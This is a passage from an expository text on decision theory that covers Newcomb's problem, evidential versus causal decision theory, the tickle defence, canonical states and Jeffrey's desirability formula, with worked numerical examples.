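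Schmidtz and Wright question the claim that she can't change the contents. The problem stipulates it, but a real person might wonder whether the predictor is a stage magician with a trapdoor under the box. Even a slight suspicion of this kind can make taking one box better by causal reasoning. Suppose she has credence d that her choice controls the contents with 95% reliability, and credence 1 − d that the contents are fixed. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains her 899,000 in expectation if she has control and loses her 1,000 if she doesn't, so it is better whenever d is above 1/900. Some readers may therefore favor one box because they never quite accepted the stipulation.

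Someone who does accept it can still take one box by rejecting the final step of the argument, that an act is the right choice if it does better whatever the fixed facts are. She would say that she aims to do what she can expect to leave her richest, given everything she knows, including what she is about to do. Stalnaker replies that this confuses changing the evidence with changing the facts. Once she has taken both boxes, it is rational for her to bet that she won't get the million, and if she had taken one, it would have been rational to bet that she would. But choosing differently would have changed only the fair betting odds, and Stalnaker thought "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act.

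Another argument involves a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whether the friend saw a million or nothing, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this without hearing from her. So if the agent should follow the advice of a well-meaning friend who knows more than she does, she should take both boxes, even if no such friend exists.

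This argument also depends on causal independence. What the friend has seen, like the teacher's forecast of the student's result, is a safe guide only if it doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and the contents of the box don't depend on that choice. Someone who already doubts that causal independence is enough to justify dominance reasoning has no new reason to be persuaded, but she has to admit that she is acting against the advice of anyone who could see the money.

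EDT has a related consequence that is harder to accept. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the box unless she pays $100,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and if the predictor is also 95% accurate in predicting this, she can expect $51,000. If she pays and then takes one box, she can expect $850,000. EDT therefore tells her to pay to avoid learning what is in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

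Neither side has won. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the problem was impossible. Philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough.

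### Smoking and the gene

Few people will ever meet such a predictor, but a common cause can produce the same structure. When evidence linking smoking to cancer became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking does cause cancer, but suppose someone believes the companies' story and enjoys smoking a little.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
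|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Smoking dominates by 1 unit. If her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, smoking scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking scores 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. Not smoking therefore scores higher when outcomes are weighted by conditional probabilities, although she is sure that it won't protect her from cancer. This happens whenever her credence in cancer is more than 10 percentage points higher given that she smokes than given that she doesn't.

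Defenders of EDT reply that in a realistic case it wouldn't. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, the desire is the evidence. Suppose she notices a strong craving and concludes that her chance of cancer is 0.75. Whether she then gives in to the craving is no further evidence about her genes. Smoking scores −6.5 and not smoking scores −7.5, so EDT also recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable "tickle" that the gene is supposed to produce.

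The same reply works for Nozick's would-be academic, who already knows which career he prefers. But it works only if the agent is aware of whatever links the gene to her choice. Stalnaker's version of the smoking case rules the reply out by stipulating that the man has no independent way to find out whether he has the relevant disposition. The reply can also fail in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have found something in the agent's brain that she can't find by introspection.

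Stalnaker's smoker is also unsure whether smoking causes cancer or a gene explains the correlation, and he thinks the two equally likely. Suppose smoking raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8 if it causes cancer and has no effect otherwise. He should then expect smoking to raise his risk by 0.3 on average, which is well over the 0.1 needed to outweigh the pleasure, given the utilities above. Causal reasoning would favour smoking only if his credence that it causes cancer were below one in six.

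### Prisoners who think alike

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure when the players are similar. Police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms and offer each the chance to confess. Each cares only about the length of her own sentence.

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if she doesn't, so it dominates. But if both confess they serve five years each, and if both stay silent they serve only one. Suppose a prisoner thinks that her partner reasons much as she does and will make the same choice with probability p, whichever choice that is. Counting each year in prison as −1:

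EU(confess) = −5p + 0 × (1 − p) = −5p

EU(stay silent) = −1 × p − 8(1 − p) = 7p − 8

Silence scores higher when 12p > 8, or p > 2/3. When p is 80%, silence scores −2.4 and confessing scores −4. But the prisoners can't communicate, and neither one's silence has any effect on whether the other stays silent.

Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves her $1,000 behind. The other prisoner's decision plays the role of the prediction. She doesn't have to be trying to predict anything, and she may decide later, provided that her decision is evidence about the agent's and causally independent of it. Another person in the same position is a rough replica of the agent, and with these payoffs the replica only has to make the same choice slightly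 more than half the time for evidential and causal decision theory to disagree.

Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, because his partner's choice would be the same whether he took it or not. Some people dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to matter, and Lewis replied that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But not all of them raise the same difficulty. If two people play repeatedly and each can respond to the other's last move, cooperating today may influence the partner's choice tomorrow, and a causal decision theorist can count that in favour of cooperating.

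*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a voter in a large election who values a win for her candidate at 100, a loss at −100, and the nuisance of voting at −1. She thinks there is only about one chance in 10,000 that a single vote will decide the result, so her own vote is worth at most about 0.02, far less than the nuisance of casting it. But she also thinks that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will reach the same decision as she does, for the same reasons. In a close race, learning that all of them were going to vote could easily raise her credence in victory by more than half a percentage point, which is enough for EDT to recommend voting.

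## Redescribing the states so that no act can change them

The voter's choice is evidence about something it barely influences, but the student's choice about studying does influence whether she passes. A defender of Savage can reply that she has picked the wrong states. Her choice doesn't change whether she is someone who would pass only by studying. If her states describe how the result depends on her choice, rather than the result itself, she can again use one probability for each state.

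### Building the states

Savage starts with states and outcomes and defines acts as functions from states to outcomes. This method starts with a set of acts, A, and a set of outcomes, C, and builds the states out of them. A *canonical state* is a function that assigns to each act the outcome it would produce. Each of the |A| acts can be assigned any of |C| outcomes, so there are at most |C| to the power |A| states. Two acts and two outcomes give four states, and three of each give 27. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, traces the construction to Gibbard and Harper, who credited it to Jeffrey.

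A canonical state is a complete list of what each act would lead to. Choosing an act determines which entry comes true but doesn't change the list.

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, call this property *unresponsiveness*. Something is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the agent thinks possible, it turns out the same whichever act she chooses. Whether a smoker gets lung cancer is responsive to whether she quits if she thinks there is a possible state in which quitting would change the outcome. The state itself is unresponsive by construction. Unresponsiveness is stricter than having the same probability under every act. For example, whether someone wins a bet on a fair coin is responsive to which side she picks, although her chance of winning is one half either way.

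Many of the functions assign an act an outcome it could never have, and the agent can rule those out. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, does this for Savage's omelet. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer, or throw it away unopened. Karni counts only outcomes that someone can observe, so throwing the egg away has one outcome, a five-egg omelet. Each way of breaking the egg has two possible outcomes of its own. With three acts and five outcomes in all, there are 5³ = 125 functions, but only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of them assign every act an outcome it could have.

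| | Good in bowl, good in saucer | Good in bowl, rotten in saucer | Rotten in bowl, good in saucer | Rotten in bowl, rotten in saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | Six-egg omelet | No omelet | No omelet |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet |

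In the two middle columns, the cook would reach opposite verdicts on the same egg depending on where she broke it, which could happen if inspection is fallible. If she is sure inspection never errs, she gives those columns a probability of zero, leaving only Savage's "good" and "rotten". Savage's version therefore assumes that inspection never errs, while Karni's lets the cook judge whether it does.

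The method doesn't require Karni's restriction to observable outcomes. For a cook who would mind wasting a good egg even if she never found out, throwing the egg away has two possible outcomes, so she needs eight states.

Redescribing the states also lets the agent have beliefs about act-state independence. Savage's businessman has four canonical states: the Republican wins whether or not he buys the property, the Democrat wins whether or not he buys it, and two more in which the purchase decides the election. He can keep his original two columns because he gives the last two states a probability of zero. Someone who thinks the purchase could change the result gives at least one of those states a positive probability, and can point to the states they disagree about.

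More limited causal beliefs also rule out states. Heckerman and Shachter describe a doctor who recommends for or against a treatment, which the patient may or may not take and which may or may not work. Two acts and four outcomes give 16 states. If the doctor thinks the recommendation can affect recovery only by affecting whether the patient takes the treatment, this rules out the four states in which the patient would do the same thing regardless of the advice but would recover after one recommendation but not the other. The doctor still has to consider 12 kinds of patient, including one who defies all advice and would have been better off following it.

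### Four types of student

The student has two acts, and each can end in a pass or a fail, so she could be any of four types. Her utilities are the same as before.

| | Pass either way | Pass only if she studies | Pass only if she doesn't study | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

The third type is possible because a night of revision might leave her too tired to think. Studying is 3 units better if she would pass only by studying, so not studying no longer dominates.

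Any dominance that depended on ignoring the act's influence also disappears in any problem where the agent keeps every combination of outcomes as a possible state. One of those states pairs the worst outcome of act a with the best outcome of act b, so a can dominate b only if a's worst outcome is better than b's best, a condition called superdominance.

Call the probabilities of the four types w, x, y and z, in the order of the columns. If the student's figures of 0.9 and 0.2 are her credences about what would happen under each act, then

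w + x = 0.9

w + y = 0.2

w + x + y + z = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives x = 0.7 + y. The equations also give w = 0.2 − y and z = 0.1 − y. None of these probabilities can be negative, so y can be anything from 0 to 0.1. That means x, the probability that she would pass only by studying, can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

Expected utility is the same throughout that range:

EU(study) = 1 × (w + x) − 8 × (y + z) = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

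EU(don't study) = 5 × (w + y) − 2 × (x + z) = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6

These are the values she got by using a different probability of passing in each row. They match because the expected utility of studying depends only on how likely she would be to pass if she studied, which is 0.9. It makes no difference how that 0.9 divides between students who needed to study and students who didn't.

Using the full set of states thus requires the agent to assign more probabilities than the decision needs. Heckerman and Shachter point out that a decision between two acts, each with two possible outcomes, needs two probabilities, while the canonical states need three. With three acts and three outcomes, the numbers are 6 and 26. The agent can often reduce the extra work by making further assumptions. For example, if the student is sure that studying couldn't make her fail, then y is 0 and x is exactly 0.7.

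### When the types matter

Any rule based only on each act's own chances of each outcome gives the same answer for the same chances, however the types divide. Expected utility is one such rule, and so is choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Rules based on regret are different because they compare what an act produced with what the other act would have produced in the same state.

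If the student studies, her regret is 4 if she would have passed anyway, 6 if she would have failed anyway, and 13 if studying made her fail. If she doesn't study, she has regret only if studying would have made her pass, and that regret is 3. Averaging these regrets favours studying by 0.7, the same margin as before, for any value of y. But suppose she especially dislikes large regrets, so she raises each regret to the power 1.5 before averaging. If y is 0, the average is 3.07 for studying and 3.64 for not studying, so she should study. If y is 0.1, the averages are 5.49 and 4.16, so she shouldn't. The answer changes when y is about 0.03, and no amount of data on how often students pass with and without studying could determine whether y is above or below that value.

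The answers to questions asked in hindsight also depend on x. If she studies and passes, the probability that she would have failed without studying is x/0.9, which can be anywhere from 78% to 89%.

The value of finding out her type before she decides also depends on y. If y is 0, she would study only if she needed to, and would expect 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.5, 1.4 more than she expects from studying without knowing her type. If y is 0.1, the gain is 1.7. Heckerman and Shachter consider this calculation one of the main uses of canonical states. A smoker can't find out whether she will get cancer before deciding whether to quit, since that may depend on her decision. But she could learn something about which state she is in from a test of how susceptible her lungs are to smoke. Such a test could be worth at most as much to her as knowing the state exactly.

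### Newcomb's problem again

The agent in Newcomb's problem can rebuild her matrix in the same way.

| | Million there either way | Million there only if she takes one box | Million there only if she takes both | Box empty either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor filled the box last night and her choice can't affect it, so she gives the two middle columns zero probability. The outer two form the matrix she started with, and taking both boxes still dominates. The middle columns have the same payoffs as "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", the states that made taking one box look better, but under the rules of the problem, neither column lists what her two acts would really produce.

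The remaining states are causally independent of her choice but still correlated with it. Her choice is therefore still evidence about which state is actual, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree just as they did before. Causal decision theorists use the same credence for a state in both rows, with states much like these that Lewis called dependency hypotheses, but the construction doesn't require her to agree with them.

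Heckerman and Shachter seem to rule this out, since they prove that whatever is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. They argue that an unresponsive variable depends only on the state, and that observing the act teaches us nothing about the state. But an agent who trusts the predictor and sees herself reaching for one box does learn something about the state, so they assume the point in dispute. They also infer from the theorem that smoking causes cancer if the decision to smoke and getting cancer are probabilistically dependent. A smoker who believed the tobacco companies' claim that a gene causes both would reject that inference. Heckerman and Shachter could answer that an agent settles her decision for herself, so it can't be a symptom of her genes, however well other people's smoking predicts theirs. That may be right, but this claim about choice needs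 its own defence, much as the tickle defence does.

The method also depends on how we read "would". Someone who thinks, as in Dorst's argument, that the predictor would have foreseen whatever she did will put nearly all her credence in the middle columns. If she assigns 0.95 to "only if she takes one box" and 0.05 to "only if she takes both", she gets the same scores as an evidential decision theorist, even though she uses the same probabilities in each row.

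### States that no one can observe

A canonical state specifies what would happen under each act, including the acts not chosen, so part of it can't be observed. In Karni's example, a patient who has surgery at one hospital can never find out how the same operation would have gone at another. Similarly, a student who studies and passes learns that she is one of the two types who pass if they study, but not whether she is the type who would have passed anyway. This is a problem for measuring credences by bets, because no one can settle a bet on whether she would have failed without studying.

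Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that redescribing the states in this way also makes Savage's axioms less compelling. In one of their examples, a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either of two urns. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Suppose she would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour she bets on. To show that this violates P2, a theorist has to define states that specify a draw from each urn, then ask her to consider the event that the two draws would differ in colour. She will draw from only one urn, so she will never know whether that event occurred. They think she might reasonably prefer violating P2 to inventing a precise probability for the unknown urn. They think the difficulty is worse when choices affect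 the world, as when a president decides whether to rescue a failing bank and will never learn what the other decision would have led to.

I think the objection is less serious than it looks for someone who only wants to maximise expected utility. The student needs the figures 0.9 and 0.2, and bets can reveal those. A bystander could bet that she will pass, with the bet called off if she doesn't study, and place a second bet that is called off if she does. No bet can reveal y, but expected utility doesn't depend on it. If the two figures are enough, however, the canonical states seem largely unnecessary, because she could have used the figures directly, one in each row, as she did before types were introduced. She does need the states to bring her decision under Savage's theorem, but they cause the most trouble there.

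### Acts that no one could perform

Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four canonical states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. With three acts and three outcomes, there are 27 states and 3²⁷ functions, more than seven trillion.

Schipper calls a function *incoherent* if it assigns to some state an outcome that no available act would produce there, and shows that most of these functions are incoherent even in the smallest case. Suppose an agent can own a firm or not own it, and either choice might bring her $100 or nothing. In one of the four states, she gets nothing whether or not she owns the firm. A function that assigns $100 to every state is therefore incoherent, and only 4 of the 16 functions are coherent.

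Every constant act is incoherent, since there is always a state in which all the available acts lead to a different outcome. Savage's theory relies on constant acts, and even Gaifman and Liu's more economical version needs two. Adding an act that would pay $100 in a state where the existing acts pay nothing doesn't help, because the canonical states must then also list the new act's results, and in some of them it pays nothing either.

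Schipper considers three solutions and finds a problem with each. One is to keep only the states in which every outcome results from some act, which makes all the functions coherent. For the student, this means deleting "pass either way" and "fail either way". To match her credences, the two remaining types would need probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to more than 1, so she can no longer express what she believes.

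Another option is to keep all the states and have the agent rank only coherent acts. That gives the theorist far fewer preferences from which to infer her probabilities. In particular, no choice between coherent acts can reveal how likely she thinks a state is if every act has the same outcome there. This does no harm under expected utility, since such a state adds the same amount to every act. It can matter to an agent who has several probability distributions in mind and judges each act by the lowest expected value that any of them gives it, a rule called maxmin expected utility. Schipper gives an example with three states:

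| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| Act b | $36 | $60 | −$36 |

The agent has two probability distributions over the three states, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Act a has an expected value of $32 under the first and $24 under the second, while b has $20 and $30. She compares the lower figures, $24 for a and $20 for b, and chooses a. If she drops state 3, where both acts have the same payoff, and rescales her probabilities, a is worth $66 or $44 and b is worth $48 or $52. The lower figures are then $44 for a and $48 for b, so she chooses b.

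The remaining option is to accept incoherent acts, as Savage did. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to him about a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. If the states are "she lives" and "she dies", Savage's theory requires the husband to consider an act whose outcome is that his wife is alive in the state where she is dead. Savage answered that he could imagine that she "dies medically and yet is restored in good health".

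Karni thinks canonical states make this less absurd. The acts are to operate or not, and one of the four states is that she would die either way. The husband can imagine a new treatment that would save her even then, and the constant act "she lives" describes its results. But Karni admits a drawback. Suppose the theorist wants to know how likely the husband thinks the operation is to succeed, without his fear of losing her distorting his answer. The husband would have to bet on the operation while imagining that his wife gets the new treatment instead, in which case no one may ever find out how the operation would have gone. Karni relies on Savage's view that we may ask people what they would do. That seems reasonable if the theory is a set of standards for checking our own decisions, but much less satisfactory if it is supposed to derive beliefs from observed behaviour.

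### Keeping to choices people can make

Schipper reports that some critics think only one of these preferences can be observed in the firm example, the one between owning the firm and not owning it. He replies that the agent could choose among all four coherent acts, which gives six pairs to compare. The two extra acts are contracts, and one of them makes her the owner in exactly those states where owning pays at least as well as not owning. To carry out that contract, someone has to know what would result from each choice. This may be possible for a firm whose profits are public whoever owns it, but no one could offer the student a contract under which she studies only if she would fail otherwise.

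*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2021) requires an agent to rank only choices she can describe, such as "if the broker recommends the stock, buy it; otherwise do nothing". If her rankings satisfy the paper's axioms, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent her as maximising expected utility. In each state, a conditional choice has the outcome of one of the simple choices it is made from, so she never has to rank an incoherent act. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) extend this approach to choices described by their results, such as raising the minimum wage to $15, and infer from the agent's preferences what else she thinks would change. Two people who disagree about whether businesses would close can then each treat the same policy as a different function. However, the states are no longer fixed in advance, and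 Blume and colleagues accept that different sets of states can fit the same preferences. An agent can also follow a conditional choice only if she can check its condition in time. The student, for example, can't check whether she is someone who would pass only if she studied.

*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the theorist sometimes has to choose between resolving all the uncertainty and keeping preferences observable. It defines a *contingency* as something that may leave some uncertainty unresolved, provided that we could in principle observe people's preferences over functions from contingencies to outcomes. In simple problems, contingencies and states are the same. An earlier version of the paper, *States and Eventualities*, makes the link to act-state independence explicit. It says the theorist tacitly assumes that eventualities, its term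 for contingencies, are independent of the process of observing preferences.

A suitable contingency for the student would be whether tomorrow's exam has an essay question. She can't influence it, and anyone can settle a bet on it afterwards, whether or not she studied. But it doesn't determine whether she passes, so for each kind of exam she still needs one probability of passing if she studies and another if she doesn't.

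## Weighting outcomes by their probability given the act

The student could skip the canonical states and use her two probabilities of passing directly, 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) makes this the general rule. Savage gives probabilities only to sets of states, but Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which can be true or false, so "I study" has a probability just as "I pass" does. An act is a proposition the agent can make true at will.

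Each proposition also has a *desirability*, V, which measures how much the agent would welcome its being true. For an act a and any partition into states s,

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) V(a and s)

The weights are now P(s | a) instead of P(s), so they can differ from row to row. For the student, the weighted sums are 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before.

### The same answer under every partition

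If the same P(s) is used for every act, the recommended act can depend on how the agent divides possibilities into states, as it did in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a worse case from Lewis, in which each state groups together equally good possibilities. Every act then gets the same score, because the state already includes whatever good the act would do.

Jeffrey's formula gives the same score however the agent divides the possibilities. To see why, suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, each settling everything she cares about. The desirability of any proposition is the average desirability of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probability given that proposition. So V(a and s) is the sum over worlds w of P(w | a and s) V(w). Putting this into the formula gives

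Σₛ P(s | a) V(a and s) = Σₛ Σ_w P(s | a) P(w | a and s) V(w)

The product P(s | a) P(w | a and s) equals P(w and s | a). Each world belongs to exactly one state, so adding these up over the states gives P(w | a), and the right-hand side becomes

Σ_w P(w | a) V(w) = V(a)

The states have dropped out. (If a state has no probability given a, we leave it out of the sum.)

Suppose the student divides the possibilities by whether the exam has an essay question, which she thinks is 50% likely whatever she does. If she studies, her chance of passing is 0.84 with an essay and 0.96 without one. Studying is then worth 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−8) = −0.44 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and the average is 0.1 again. The calculation works even though these states don't determine whether she passes.

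An agent can even use the outcomes themselves as the partition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between £10 and a coin flip that pays £20 or nothing, where nobody will flip the coin if the agent takes the £10. It is hard to say what the states are, since "the coin lands heads" is false whenever the agent takes the money. But the agent only needs to know how likely each payoff is given each choice, and both options have an expected payoff of £10.

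Savage's formula is a special case of Jeffrey's. If every state is probabilistically independent of the acts, then P(s | a) = P(s). If each act and state together also determine everything the agent cares about, then V(a and s) is the utility of the outcome, u(a, s). Jeffrey's formula then becomes Savage's, Σₛ P(s) u(a, s). Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that real people can rarely describe their decisions in a way that meets both conditions, and that when they can't, Savage's formula may recommend different acts under different descriptions.

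Jeffrey's agent can also violate P2, Savage's rule that an outcome two acts share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose our walker thinks a soaking is slightly worse at five o'clock (−10) than at six (−9), and a dry walk is worth z at either time. Her credence in rain is 0.1 if she leaves at five and 0.6 if she leaves at six, so leaving at five scores −1 + 0.9z and leaving at six scores −5.4 + 0.4z. If z is 0, she should leave at five. If a dry walk means running into someone she dreads, and z is −20, the scores are −19 and −13.4, so she should leave at six. The shared outcome matters because her departure time affects how likely it is.

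### What preferences leave open

Jeffrey's theory has its own representation theorem, which rests on work by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent ranks propositions instead of functions from states to outcomes. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the axioms. The structural axioms require that the ranking be complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent be able to divide any proposition more finely. *Averaging* requires that if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both.

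*Impartiality* concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are incompatible and both have desirability 0, while C is incompatible with each and has desirability 1. The desirability of "A or C" is then P(C)/(P(A) + P(C)), and that of "B or C" is P(C)/(P(B) + P(C)). If the agent ranks the two equally, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires that the result not depend on the choice of C.

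The test only compares propositions that the agent ranks equally, so it leaves her credences partly undetermined. Let k be any number for which 1 + kV(X) is positive for every proposition X she considers possible. Multiply each P(X) by 1 + kV(X), rescale so that the total is 1, and replace each V(X) with V(X)/(1 + kV(X)). The new credences are still additive, because P(X)V(X), like P(X), is additive over incompatible propositions. The new desirabilities are still weighted averages, and they rank everything in the same order. The new pair of functions therefore represents her preferences just as well as the old pair.

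The umbrella's owner has a credence in rain of 0.30 whatever she does. Setting k to 0.05 changes that credence to 0.31 given that she takes the umbrella and 0.18 given that she leaves it. It also changes the desirability of walking home soaked from −10 to −20. Taking the umbrella is still more desirable, at −0.73 compared with −3.53 for leaving it. Even an observer who knew her entire ranking of propositions couldn't tell whether she thinks the weather is independent of whether she takes the umbrella.

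Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, given his assumption that outcomes are worth the same in every state. Jeffrey's yields one only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the agent, because any k other than 0 would then make 1 + kV(X) negative for some X. The lack of a single function in other cases is a serious problem for anyone who thinks credences are nothing more than patterns in preference, but it matters less to someone who would ask the walker what forecast she has heard.

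### Agents who are part of the world

Jeffrey's framework also appeals to people who want a theory for an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. They require the theory to represent every proposition she can consider, including those about herself and her own choices, without making her rank things she thinks impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement, because it gives her no credences about her acts and makes her rank functions such as "nuclear war if the coin lands heads, peace if it lands tails", even if she is sure that no coin has that power. In Jeffrey's framework, she can include "I flip the coin" among her propositions, and she doesn't have to rank anything she is sure is impossible.

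This is a good argument for Jeffrey's framework, but it doesn't establish Jeffrey's rule. Someone could put all her propositions in one collection, give each a credence, and still choose by what her acts would cause. The argument also assumes that she can have credences about her own choices while making them, which is disputed.

### Luce and Krantz

Luce and Krantz published another theory with conditional probabilities in 1971. They kept Savage's functions but allowed an act to rule some states out. If you fly, for example, you can't have a car crash on the way, so the function for flying has no value in states where you crash your car. An act is then a function f defined only on some event A, and its expected utility is

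U(f on A) = Σₛ P(s | A) u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states in A. This looks very like Jeffrey's formula.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that the likeness is misleading. The states compatible with flying are exactly those in which you fly, so A is the proposition that you fly, and P(A) is a probability for your own act, which Spohn thinks no decision theory should contain. He therefore reads A as something you might learn, and "f on A" as an ordinary act considered on the supposition that you have learned A. On this reading, acts don't rule out states, and every available act needs an outcome in every state, as in Savage. Luce and Krantz's improvement on Savage is then that they let the value of an outcome depend on the state.

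Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, likewise considers their theory closer to Savage's than to Jeffrey's. He objects that it requires people to rank strange disjunctions of decisions, each conditional on a different event.

Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn, which gives each act its own probability distribution over outcomes and assigns no probability to the acts. The student would have one distribution for studying and another for not studying. All these distributions are hard to derive from her preferences. Spohn says that deriving even one probability function already seemed remarkable, and that deriving several would be a much greater feat. Balch and Fishburn managed it only by adding probabilities that were not derived from preferences. Spohn accepts this because he thinks credences make sense whether or not anyone can define them in terms of preferences.

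### Good news and the tickle defence

The main objection to Jeffrey's rule is that it counts good news in an act's favor, as well as good effects. V(a) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she is going to do a. She might be glad because of what a would cause, or because a is a sign of something good it doesn't cause, and P(s | a) doesn't separate the two. The smoker who thinks a gene causes both smoking and cancer gives smoking the same low score as she would if she thought smoking caused cancer.

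*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions two advantages that anyone who rejects the rule has to give up. Probabilistic independence is much better understood than causation, a notion Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from philosophy. And if V measures desirability, the critic has to say that a rational person will sometimes pick the less desirable of two acts. Armendt answers that there are two kinds of preference, one for news and one for action, and that Jeffrey's axioms fit only the first. He argues that someone who prefers taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem violates Impartiality.

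Ellery Eells and Jeffrey tried to show that the two kinds of preference agree for an agent who knows herself well enough. The tickle defence of the smoker relied on her craving. Eells wanted something that any rational agent would have, and chose her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a *metatickle*. As Armendt sets it out, the argument has three premises:

1. A rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and she knows this.
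2. She is aware, or aware enough, of what they are.
3. If she sometimes chooses one thing and ends up doing another, these slips are no more likely in one direction than in the other.

Suppose a gene or a brain state explains why an agent's act is correlated with some state s. By the first premise, it can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Let R be a full description of them. Once she knows R, she learns nothing more about the gene or brain state from her choice, so R *screens off* the state s from the act: P(s | a and R) = P(s | R) for every act a. Jeffrey's formula then has the same weights in every row, and the smoker should smoke. The reply, if it works, therefore does so by making the states probabilistically independent of the acts again.

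Jeffrey's own version relies on the credences and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation, since those are the ones she acts on. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that neither Eells's basic argument nor Jeffrey's explains how she gets from her initial attitudes to her final ones.

Lewis objected to the first two premises because some people don't choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires alone, or don't know what those are. A theory of rational choice should still give these people advice, and the advice from Jeffrey's theory may be wrong. Calling them less than ideally rational doesn't help much, because they are the ones who need the advice.

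According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Horwich objects that someone who knows her beliefs and desires perfectly may still not know how they produce her choice. She may doubt, for instance, that she maximises expected utility. If a predictor has studied how she decides, her choice is still evidence of what it found. Eells developed a version of the tickle defence in which she learns about herself as she deliberates, but Howard Sobel argued that it doesn't cover every case. Sobel added that even where Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason.

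The third premise fails in Bas van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Armendt discusses. Two prisoners who think alike know that each may slip in carrying out a decision, and that their slips tend to coincide. Suppose a prisoner knows that both have decided to confess, that each has a one in ten chance of staying silent by mistake, and that when one slips the other does too nine times in ten. Her partner is then silent with probability 0.9 given that she is silent, and about 0.01 given that she confesses. With the prison sentences from the earlier example, staying silent scores −0.9 − 0.8 = −1.7 and confessing scores about −4.9. Jeffrey's rule favours silence, although she knows her own mind completely and can't affect what her partner does.

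Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), reply that an agent who expects slips like these shouldn't think of her situation as one for rational choice. That is plausible if she will end up doing the same thing whatever she decides. But Armendt points out that slips can be more likely in one direction without being inevitable, and a prisoner whose decisions take effect nine times in ten still has good reason to think about what to decide. Huttegger defends a more modest agreement between the two theories, which he says differ only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

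### Credences about one's own acts

The usual definition of P(s | a) divides by P(a), the agent's credence that she will do a. Spohn thinks it absurd for an agent to have a credence about something she can do or not do as she pleases. Isaac Levi summed up a similar view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Neither denies that other people can predict her choice, or that she can predict choices she isn't yet deliberating about.

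If they are right, the ban goes well beyond acts. If the walker's overall credence in rain on her walk is 0.35, her credences of 0.1 and 0.6 given each departure time imply that

P(five) = (0.35 − 0.6)/(0.1 − 0.6) = 0.5

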